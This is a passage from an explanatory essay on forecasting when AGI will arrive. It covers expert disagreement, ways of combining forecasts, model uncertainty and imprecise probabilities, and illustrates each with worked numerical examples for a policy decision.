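Yudkowsky supports this with cases in which even the inventors didn't expect an invention soon. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Outsiders know even less, because the date depends on what the leading team knows, not the average expert. Yudkowsky chose these examples to make one point, though, and leaders in a field are also unreliable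 in the other direction. Herbert Simon and the other early AI pioneers were at the front of their field, and they expected success decades too early.

The essay also describes a conference panel on which famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. The panelists had been sure of their forecast for the coming decades without having worked out what it implied for the next two years.

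*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm, if people agreed in advance that AGI would soon follow. AI reached the gold-medal standard by July 2025, but the following spring LEAP's median expert still forecast AGI for 2050. Some people had earlier considered chess, Go or the Turing test the decisive sign, and AI passed those milestones without producing agreement that AGI was near either.

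The RAND review proposes its own trigger: people should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. In March 2026, AI had already passed that point by Redwood Research's estimate for easily checked software tasks, but was far short of it by METR's estimate. Whether the trigger has been met depends on which tasks one counts, and Yudkowsky predicted this kind of argument.

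The essay's explanation has held up less well than its prediction. By late 2026, raising the alarm no longer took courage. In September, Brown (2026) told a national television news audience in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the industry thought AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* experts' view that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Nextgov, which carried Croxton's article, also reported that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his election victory speech to attack technology leaders who "warn that the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction". Many people now discuss the danger openly. They still disagree because they read the evidence differently, not because they fear looking foolish.

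The prediction is not yet confirmed, because an agreed warning could still come in 2027. But the prediction affects how much comfort to take from the lack of agreement. Suppose the chance of no agreed warning by now is 90% if AGI is two years away and 99% if it is much further off. Someone who initially put the chance of AGI within two years at 20% should then lower it only to about 18.5%.

### Questions for discounting a forecast

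Readers can use these questions to decide how far to trust a new predicted date for AGI. A bad answer is usually a reason to widen the range of dates, and only sometimes to move it later.

- How much has to change before the date? Two years of fast progress can be harder to forecast than ten years in a field that hardly moves.
- Has the forecaster been scored on questions of a similar length and kind? A good record on elections six months away says little about inventions in the 2040s.
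- Where does the forecast turn something measurable into AGI? Ask what happens to the date if that threshold is ten times higher. If the date moves from 2029 to 2031, the threshold hardly matters. If it moves to 2045, the threshold is most of the forecast.
- What does the forecast assume about money, chips and law? A careful forecaster should be able to give one date for a world in which investment falls by half and another for a world in which AI doubles the speed of research.
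- Do the short-range and long-range probabilities fit together? A forecaster whose yearly chance of AGI rises or falls sharply should be able to say why.
- What does the forecaster gain if people believe the date, and can anyone without that interest check the evidence?
- What is the least impressive thing the forecaster is confident AI will not do in the next two years? Someone who cannot answer has no grounds for being confident about the next twenty.

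## Representing the uncertainty as one probability distribution

Forecasters who accept ordinary probability put everything they are uncertain about, including the reliability of their forecasting method, into one probability distribution over arrival dates for AGI. A carefully built distribution can express a great deal of doubt, although critics object that forecasters who use one claim to know more than anybody does.

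### The case for ordinary probability

Probabilities that follow the usual rules cannot contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2036, a 30% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2060, and a 30% chance of arriving later or never. If the forecaster therefore sells a ticket on each outcome for 30 cents, and the winning ticket pays $1, a customer can buy all three for 90 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. The forecaster's certain loss of 10 cents shows that the three probabilities are inconsistent, which matters even if nobody places the bets.

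Probabilities also make honest forecasting pay. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster has no control over the first term, and the second is zero only when the stated probability is the one the forecaster believes. Someone who believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for saying the event will not happen. In a review of scoring rules, Nane and Cooke distinguish rewarding honesty from rewarding quality, and a forecaster can be entirely honest and still know very little.

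Decision-makers also need probabilities. The ministry with the $20 million plan could not tell from a forecast of "very uncertain" whether the chance of AGI is above or below 5%.

### Mixing definitions

A forecaster who is unsure what "AGI" will be taken to mean can combine several definitions in a mixture distribution, which is a weighted average of the distributions for each one. Here is an example with invented numbers:

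| Definition | Chance by the end of 2030 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats typical workers at most computer-based tasks | 80% | 0.3 | 24% |
| Beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 15% | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Does every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 3% | 0.2 | 0.6% |

The contributions add up to about 32%. Suppose a contract pays out if AGI exists by the end of 2030 but does not define AGI, so a court will have to choose a definition. If each weight is the chance that the court picks that definition, regardless of what AI has achieved by then, 32% is the chance of a payout. Without a court or something like it, the weights only show how much the forecaster favours each definition, and 32% is not the probability of any event.

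Three-quarters of the total comes from the loosest definition, so someone planning for machines that can replace whole professions should use 15% instead. Swapping the first and last weights would lower the total to 24% without changing what the forecaster thinks AI will do.

Suppose 30% of a panel hold the loosest definition, 50% the middle one and 20% the strictest. Any system that meets a stricter definition here also meets the looser ones. The 32% is then the expected share of the panel who will say in 2030 that AGI exists. The chance that a majority will say so is only 15%, because a majority requires the middle definition to be met. It is also easy to mistake the expected share for the chance of a majority, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* found this mistake in the report on LEAP's progress question.

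### Doubt about the world and doubt about the word

Now suppose that by the end of 2030, AI has clearly met the loosest definition and failed the other two. The three chances become 100%, 0% and 0%, and the mixture gives 30%. That is hardly changed from 32%, even though we now know what AI could do by 2030. All the remaining doubt is about which definition the court will choose, and further tests of the AI can't reduce it.

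In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers on the ground can sensibly plan for being inside it, for example by bringing ropes, but once they are in a thin haze, they may be unable to agree whether they have entered it. Ord thinks vague terms such as AGI are useful from a distance and less useful close up, and that it is already debatable whether we have reached AGI. The argument over Astra in September fits his account well.

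A forecaster should therefore publish the separate rows of the table, and combine them only for a purpose that supplies the weights.

### Doubt about the model

Each row may itself come from a model or argument that is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with this problem for estimates of catastrophic risk. They point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

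P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

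The correction works in the other direction for very high estimates. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that AI will beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation by the end of 2035. A forecaster thinks the model has a 50% chance of being sound, and would give the event 20% without it. The overall chance is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 57.5%. This is how the answer changes with the two judgements:

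| Chance the model is sound | 3% if it is not | 20% if it is not | 50% if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 67.4% | 72.5% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% |

The 3% in the column heading is close to Davidson's base rate for the ten years from 2026. It is probably too low as a fallback, because a forecaster who rejects one model still knows how much AI has improved.

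Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by splitting the argument into theory, model and calculation. They count each part as sound if it is accurate enough for the purpose, so a simplified model can be sound. For an AGI forecast, the theory might be that more computing power and research effort are enough to produce AGI, and the model might be a particular growth curve and threshold. If the theory has a 70% chance of being sound, the model has a 75% chance if the theory is right, and the calculation has a 95% chance, then the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.95, or about 50%.

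Those figures are guesses, but Ord and colleagues show that errors are common even in careful work. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes, mostly in rounding and copying. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

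Allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound changes a confident sceptic's forecast more, in proportion, than a confident optimist's. For example, a forecaster might have an argument that gives AGI a 0.1% chance by 2035, but think the argument only 90% likely to be sound. If the forecaster would otherwise say 20%, the overall chance is about 2.1%, or 21 times the original figure.

The same reasoning shows how much less an observer should trust a model after a surprise. Under the most aggressive AI Futures model of August 2026, the speedup inferred that November had a probability below 4%. Suppose an observer had thought the model 80% likely to be sound, and the speedup 30% likely if the model was unsound. If the speedup is real, the observer's trust in the model should fall from 80% to about 35%. Filtering the model's runs, as Lifland's group did, does not account for the possibility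 that the model is unsound.

A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 9%. AGI forecasting models are seldom independent, because they share so much of their data.

A forecaster can combine several models by giving each a weight and adding up the weighted results, as with definitions. In 2023, Epoch AI weighted five models by its staff's judgements of how trustworthy they were. Cotra's biological anchors got half the weight and had a median of 2052. Davidson's method got 28% and gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2100. The combined distribution had a median of 2089 and a 90th percentile of 3022. The models are now out of date, but the example shows how a few long-tailed models can move a median by decades.

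### The shape of the curve

Most published AGI distributions rise quickly to an early peak and then have a long right tail. One reason is that AGI cannot arrive in the past but could be centuries away. Another is that forecasters tend to be wrong by a multiple. Someone who expects AGI in nine years, but could be off by a factor of three either way, has a range of 3 to 27 years, which extends six years before the estimate and 18 years after it. I. J. Good's 1959 guess had the same lopsided shape.

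Ord uses a distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo published by early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The probability was 28% for the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Ord points out that almost anyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean between three and five, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of less than one year and a 10% chance of more than 25. Ord's own distribution, for AI that transforms the world, is even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to 100.

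A median also doesn't show how likely AGI is to arrive early. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2040. The first gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 95% chance by 2050, while the second gives it 25% by 2030 and only 70% by 2100. These are very different forecasts for anyone preparing for the next few years.

The curve need not reach 100%, because AGI may never arrive, and the Forecasting Research Institute's question to LEAP allows for this. If a forecaster gives "never" a probability of *s*, the overall median is the date when the curve for cases where AGI does arrive reaches 0.5/(1 − *s*). That is 62.5% if *s* is 20% and 83% if *s* is 40%. If *s* is above 50%, there is no median. Any nonzero *s* also makes the average date meaningless.

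In the reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski advises against summarizing the researchers' survey with only the year when AGI becomes 50% likely, and asks people to quote at least two points on the curve. Adamczewski also checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation, six gave only the HLMI date, which is much earlier, and one gave both.

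### Turning survey answers into a curve

Grace's team fitted a gamma distribution, a standard lopsided curve, to each researcher's answers. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three points each person gave. One respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of responses. But replacing them with curves that matched every answer exactly barely changed the average, so the problem matters mostly when quoting individual forecasts.

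The way the analyst combines the curves matters more. Suppose five people give AGI by some year chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. Answers about full automation by 2080 and 2100 were split like this, with one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The mean falls between the clusters, where few answers lie, while the median jumps from one cluster to the other as the majority changes. The median therefore makes the group look more certain about the timing than it is. Adamczewski used the median anyway, which put the combined 50% date for HLMI and full automation at 2073, but had very little confidence that it was better than the mean.

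### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Forecasters also disagree about whether to average probabilities or the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. To average log-odds, one multiplies two people's odds together, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. The two methods treat extreme answers very differently:

| Optimist | Sceptic | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
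|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 41% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 9% |

Averaging log-odds lets the sceptic's 0.1% in the second row dominate the result, while averaging probabilities gives it little influence. Averaging log-odds is therefore better if the sceptic has excellent reasons for that forecast, but worse if the sceptic is merely overconfident.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that averaging probabilities is right when one expert has the correct model and nobody knows which. It also shows that averaging log-odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide their probability for AGI's arrival between early, middle, and late or never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. Averaging their log-odds gives every period about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the chance of early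 arrival depends on whether anyone asked about the other two periods separately.

A commenter on that post replied that log-odds averages and medians have consistently beaten averages of probabilities on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. The commenter also simulated forecasters who all watch the same evidence unfold but stop at different times. The more extreme forecasts tend to come from those who watched longest, so those forecasts deserve extra weight.

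Sometimes neither average is right. If two experts start at 50% and separate pieces of evidence bring each of them down to 25%, someone with both pieces should say 10%. For the same reason, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes, an average of well-calibrated forecasts is not itself well calibrated.

For AGI dates, averaging probabilities seems the better default. The experts disagree largely about which model of AI progress is correct, and no AGI questions have been settled, so we can't check whether the people who give extreme answers are right to be so confident. Averaging log-odds also has a practical problem, because many researchers in the survey answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the whole average zero. Adamczewski tried capping the extremes and found that averaging probabilities was roughly equivalent to raising every answer below 10% to 10%, lowering every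 answer above 90% to 90%, and then averaging log-odds. The drawback of averaging probabilities is that capping answers this much discards a lot of what people said.

Averaging the dates themselves is worse. Say one expert's 80% interval is 2027 to 2033 and another's is 2050 to 2090. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from about 2038 to 2062, which starts with more than a decade that both experts consider unlikely. A mixture of their distributions keeps both peaks. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared such methods across 49 studies in which experts estimated quantities that later became known. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, combining their full distributions with equal weights improved predictions by 29%. Weighting the distributions by each expert's past performance raised the improvement to 58%. AGI forecasters can only partly follow this approach, because they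 would have to base performance weights on short-range questions.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

The width of an averaged distribution reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Its variance is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. If one expert expects AGI around 2040 and another around 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, both terms are 100. The averaged distribution then has a standard deviation of the square root of 200, or about 14 years.

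LEAP's forecasts come close to this even split. Across all the questions in the first three surveys that let experts give a range, each expert's own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts made up 51%. On the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, for example, the middle half of experts had medians between 9% and 30%, while a typical expert's own middle range was 9% to 28%. These surveys came before LEAP asked for the date of AGI, so the split for that question could be different. If it were the same, getting all the experts to agree on a central date would narrow the pooled standard deviation by only about 30%.

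Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2020), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that a policymaker should treat the uncertainty of a combined forecast as that of a typical forecaster drawn at random from the group. They split this uncertainty into disagreement among the forecasters and the volatility of shocks that affect them all. A war over Taiwan's chip factories would upset every AGI forecast, so the combined forecast could be very uncertain even if the forecasters all agreed.

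Even if experts agreed on when AGI will arrive, they could still disagree about its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) uses a variance decomposition of experts' growth and employment forecasts, and finds that experts disagree more about the economic effects of capable AI than about how fast AI will improve.

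## Representing the uncertainty without a single distribution

Critics of single probabilities think that stating one number implies more knowledge about AGI than anyone has. Even a very wide distribution gives an exact probability for every date, such as 31.7% by 2036, and the evidence doesn't justify that precision.

A single probability leaves out how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in fifty of a hundred tosses, while another, which may have any bias in either direction, has never been tossed. Heads on the next toss gets 50% in both cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the philosopher James Joyce describes the difference as one of weight (how much evidence there is) rather than balance (which way it points).

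Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows up when new evidence arrives. By Laplace's rule, one head raises the probability of heads on the next flip from 50% to 67% for the untested coin, but only to 50.5% for the tested coin. AGI forecasters could likewise publish how much particular news would change their probabilities. But this difference in updating doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the tested coin, since both bets have the same expected value today.

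In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Elga (2010) argues that we should give a single probability rather than a range, even when 50% seems to have no more basis than any other number. Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The chance that the next object will be toothpaste could be 18%, 54% or 91%, which is why a range such as 10% to 80% is a tempting answer.

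### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability can explain. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one marble and can bet on its colour:

| Bet | Wins $1 if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | exactly 1/3 |
| II | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
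| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, because they like to know the odds. Preferring I means treating red as more likely than blue, but preferring IV means treating "blue or yellow" as more likely than "red or yellow", and so blue as more likely than red. These views contradict each other, so people who make both choices are not maximizing expected value with any single set of probabilities. Their choices make sense if they judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning.

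This pattern is common in experiments, though some studies have found it less often than the textbooks suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a less flattering explanation, which it credits to Al-Najjar and Weinstein. In ordinary life, people who offer a bet often know something the other side doesn't, so participants may have learned to avoid bets with hidden odds. That habit would be sensible for bets on AGI, because someone who offers a bet on a company's next model may work at that company.

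### Sets of probabilities

An imprecise probability uses a set of distributions in place of a single one. The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the highest. When new evidence arrives, the forecaster updates every distribution in the set by the ordinary rules. Joyce pictures the set as a committee whose members each have a complete and exact opinion.

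The statistician Peter Walley connected the two values to betting. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a range of 3% to 80% would pay up to 3 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens, and would sell one for 80 cents or more. At prices in between, the forecaster would rather not trade. Someone with a single probability of 30% would trade at any price, buying below 30 cents, selling above it, and doing either at exactly 30 cents.

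Isaac Levi, another philosopher, distinguished this from imperfect self-knowledge, in which a person has an exact opinion but can't put a figure on it. Levi was interested in people who think clearly about the evidence and conclude that it doesn't support an exact figure.

Spreading probability evenly over the possibilities does not avoid the problem, because the result depends on which quantity it is spread over. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AGI will take between 10 and 100 more years at a steady pace. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, the median wait is 55 years. The forecaster could also describe the range as a speed, with each year covering between 1% and 10% of the distance left today. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the median speed is 5.5% a year and the median wait is about 18 years, which is 37 years shorter. A set of distributions can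 include both, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose between them.

### What the set contains for AGI

For AGI, the set should include every distribution that the evidence and the admissible definitions permit. In the previous section, three invented definitions gave AGI chances of 80%, 15% and 3% by the end of 2030, and weighting them produced a mixture of 32%. Without a court to supply the weights, a forecaster can instead report the range of 3% to 80%.

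Competing models widen the range of probabilities for each definition of AGI, and so does not knowing how developments are related. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will be able to do all non-physical work by 2040, and a 50% chance that robots will be able to do all physical work by then. If the forecaster has no idea how the two are related, the chance of both could be anything from 20% to 50%.

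A set of distributions can also preserve agreement that an average loses. Suppose one expert gives a breakthrough in memory and a breakthrough in robotics a 1/3 chance each, another gives each of them 2/3, and both experts think the two are independent. Averaging the experts' distributions gives each breakthrough a 50% chance and the pair about 28%. Independence would require 25%, so the average implies a connection that both experts reject. Someone unsure which expert is right might accept that connection, because one breakthrough would be evidence for the optimist's estimate of the other. But reporting the connection as the experts' shared opinion would be wrong.

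The range has exact endpoints, so a critic can fairly ask why it starts at 3% rather than 2% or 4%. The best answer is that the endpoints only have to be accurate enough for the decision at hand.

### One decision under three rules

Suppose a ministry can pay 10 for a precaution that would avert a loss of 100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. It doesn't know which of the three definitions describes the AI that would cause the loss, and it has no basis for weighting them. The precaution's expected net value is 100*p* − 10, where *p* is the chance that AGI arrives by then. This value ranges from −7 at 3% to +70 at 80%, and is zero at 10%.

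Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Doing nothing is best below 10% and the precaution is best above it, so the ministry may do either. Levi adds conditions for choosing among the permitted options, and these depend on the decision-maker's values.

Maximality rules out an option only if some single alternative is better under every distribution. It also permits both options here. The two rules come apart when there is a compromise, such as a half-measure that costs 6 and averts 45 of the loss:

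| Option | Net value at 3% | At 10% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-measure | −4.65 | −1.5 | +30 |
| Full precaution | −7 | 0 | +70 |

The half-measure is never the best of the three options, so E-admissibility excludes it. But doing nothing is better only when *p* is below about 13%, and the full precaution is better only when *p* is above about 7%. Neither option beats the half-measure across the whole range, so maximality permits it.

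The worst-case expected value rule selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Applied to the net values in the table, it selects doing nothing, because the precaution could be worth −7 and doing nothing is always worth 0. This seems odd for such a cautious rule. It happens because the table measures values relative to doing nothing, and so leaves out the loss the ministry would suffer if it did nothing and AGI arrived. When that loss is included, the ministry's expected loss is 10 with the precaution and between 3 and 80 without it. The worst cases are 10 and 80, so the rule selects the precaution.

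The analysis should use complete outcomes, because the loss would be real. E-admissibility and maximality give the same answers whether or not it does, since they compare options under one distribution at a time. Worst-case reasoning can give different answers, so anyone who uses it should say what the worst case includes.

In this example, the worst-case rule means acting on the highest probability in the set. The ministry would buy the precaution if the range were 3% to 11%, and also if one model gave 80% and every other model gave 3%. Whoever chooses which models to include therefore largely determines whether the ministry buys it.

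### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down a certain profit. Let H be "AGI arrives by the end of 2030". Someone offers a forecaster two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The forecaster knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about H between them. Taking both bets guarantees $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever the chance of H.

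A forecaster with a single probability never refuses both bets, because Bet A is attractive below 60% and Bet B above 40%. For a forecaster with a range of 3% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A runs from −$5 to +$14.25, and that of Bet B from −$9.25 to +$10. E-admissibility and maximality permit this forecaster to refuse each bet when it is offered, and so to end up with nothing.

Elga considers several ways out and rejects them all:

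- The forecaster could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 41.5%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $41.50, so the evidence would support an exact price after all, and there would be little reason to object to exact probabilities.
- Refusing Bet A could narrow the range to 60–80%, which makes Bet B attractive. But then choices would change beliefs without any new evidence, as if putting on a raincoat were a reason to expect rain.
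- The forecaster could plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A, or judge the two refusals together as one irrational sequence. Elga replies that Bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not anyone offered Bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities. This does not mean that everyone with the same evidence must have the same ones.

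Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012), Elga conceded that his argument does not work against the worst-case rule. A forecaster who follows this rule and looks ahead will see that after taking Bet A, adding Bet B turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. After refusing Bet A, the forecaster would refuse Bet B too and get nothing. The rule therefore requires taking Bet A and then Bet B.

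In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think a rule can legitimately permit refusing both bets. They also think Elga's argument would prove too much, because it would rule out any two goods that a person cannot rank, such as a career and a friendship.

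A ministry that knows what offers are coming can also avoid the problem in practice by choosing among complete plans at the start. Refusing both offers is worth $0 and taking both is worth $5 under every distribution, so E-admissibility and maximality both exclude refusing both. A budget or a contract can then hold the ministry to its plan. Elga's money-minded gambler has no comparable way to commit. Unlike someone with a single probability, though, the ministry does have to look ahead.

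### Evidence that widens the range

Roger White's 2010 objection concerns dilation, in which learning something widens a range of probabilities. Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether a secretive laboratory's system has passed some internal test, and gives the probability that it passed a range of 0% to 100%. A colleague who knows the result writes "passed" and "failed" on opposite sides of a fair coin, with the true result on the heads side. The colleague has painted over the heads and tails designs so that nobody can tell which side is which. The colleague tosses the coin, and it lands with "passed" facing up.

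Before the toss, every distribution in the set gave heads a 50% chance. Under a distribution that gives the system a 90% chance of having passed, "Passed" lands face up if the system passed and the coin came up heads (45%), or if the system failed and the coin came up tails (5%). After "Passed" lands face up, this distribution gives heads a chance of 45 out of 50, or 90%. A distribution that gave the system a 20% chance of having passed now gives heads 20%. Across the set, the forecaster's probability for heads has gone from exactly 50% to a range of 0% to 100%.

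The same would have happened if "failed" had landed face up, so the forecaster knew before the toss that the range for heads would widen whatever the coin showed. According to philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, people who expect to reach a certain opinion by responding rationally to evidence should already hold it. The forecaster should then have given heads a range of 0% to 100% before the toss, which is absurd for a fair coin.

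Joyce accepts the dilation but denies that the two results lead to the same opinion. If "passed" lands face up, the distributions that favoured a pass now favour heads, and if "failed" lands face up, they favour tails. The range of probabilities for heads is the same either way, but the sets of distributions differ, so there is no single future opinion for the forecaster to adopt in advance.

Topey (2012), in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, replies that such differences don't matter when probabilities are exact. In Topey's example, Mark gives a 30% chance that Amanda came to a party. Tomorrow a friend will tell him either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. Either message would raise the 30% to 50%, so he should move to 50% today, even though the two messages would leave him with different beliefs about how the guests'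 attendance is connected. Topey sees no reason to treat imprecise probabilities differently.

The most convincing defence of dilation applies when the set represents the views of several people. Panel members who disagree about the laboratory would all give heads a probability of 50% before the toss and different probabilities afterwards, yet none of them would have reasoned badly. Deep uncertainty about AGI often involves this kind of disagreement.

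Under the worst-case rule, however, dilation can require people to pay to avoid information, as Elga also mentions. Suppose the forecaster can bet on heads, winning $12 or losing $10. Before the forecaster looks at the coin, the bet is worth $1. After looking, its worst case is a loss of $10, so the forecaster would refuse it. Anyone who foresees this should pay up to $1 not to look. It would be alarming if a ministry refused to read an evaluation of a new AI system for that reason.

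Dilation also shows that the width of a range is a poor measure of how much evidence supports it. The forecaster's range for heads was narrow because the coin was fair, and it widened after the forecaster learned more. A range can also be wide despite plenty of evidence, as when two good witnesses contradict each other.

### Learning from near-total ignorance

A forecaster who starts with a range of 0% to 100% can never learn anything. Suppose news arrives that is ten times as likely if AGI comes by 2030 as if it doesn't. Each distribution's odds go up tenfold, with these results:

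| Range before the news | Range after |
|---|---|
| 3% to 80% | 24% to 98% |
| 0.1% to 99.9% | 1% to 99.99% |
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The last range stays the same because, for every probability strictly between 0% and 100%, some distribution in the set started with a probability that the evidence moves to exactly that value. No amount of ordinary evidence narrows the range. Someone who responds to every AI advance with "anything could happen" may have a belief of this kind.

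Walley didn't see this as a problem, because he thought complete ignorance was a trivial state from which nobody should expect much. He recommended starting with a range that is nearly as wide but that evidence can still change. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would discard any distribution that had made the evidence extremely unlikely, though nobody has worked out exactly how to do this.

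Walley's advice suits AGI, because nobody is completely ignorant about it, but the choice of where to start the range still has large consequences. With a range of 3–80%, evidence 3.6 times as likely if AGI comes by 2030 as if it doesn't would lift the whole range above the ministry's break-even point, and all three rules would then favour the precaution. If the range started at 0.1%, the evidence would have to be 111 times as likely.

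Ranges are also hard to score. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, which shows that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. This means no rule rewards honest reporting of a range the way the Brier score rewards honest reporting of a single number, so a forecaster who says "3% to 80%" is harder to hold to account than one who says "30%".

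### Scenarios without probabilities

A scenario describes one course of events in enough detail for people to work out its consequences. Planners often use several without saying how likely each one is. One scenario might have AI replacing researchers in 2027, another might have progress stalling when funding runs out, and a third might have steady improvement until the 2050s.

Scenarios can include details that a probability distribution over arrival dates leaves out. A ministry given a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 still doesn't know whether one company will have it or ten, or whether the public will know. People who write out the events have to answer such questions, and may notice an early sign to watch for.

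Each event added to a scenario makes the scenario less likely, but often more persuasive. If AGI by 2030 has a 20% chance, and there is a 50% chance that it would then come from an American company and a 40% chance that such a company would keep it secret for six months, the full scenario has a 4% chance.

Leaving out probabilities also doesn't stop readers from assigning their own. Given three scenarios, many will take the middle one as the forecast or treat all three as equally likely.

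The ministry can use scenarios to identify the futures in which it would lose 100, but it can't decide from scenarios alone whether to spend 10 to avert that loss. The spending breaks even if those futures have a combined probability of 10%, and officials often find it easier to say whether a probability is above or below 10% than to estimate it. Planners can also use scenarios to look for a plan that does tolerably well in all of them, which requires no probabilities.

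### Are AI risk probabilities fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, or to private companies using them. But they argue that a government that imposes burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, owes them a justification that a forecaster's hunch can't provide.

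They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and think each one fails:

- Induction needs a reference class, and extinction by AI resembles nothing that has happened. Past animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution reveal nothing about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.
- Deduction needs a trustworthy model. Scientists have one for asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones. Forecasts that compare computers with brains rest on much weaker assumptions.
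- Subjective judgement needs a track record. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the superforecasters put it at 0.38% or less, and no record shows whom to believe.

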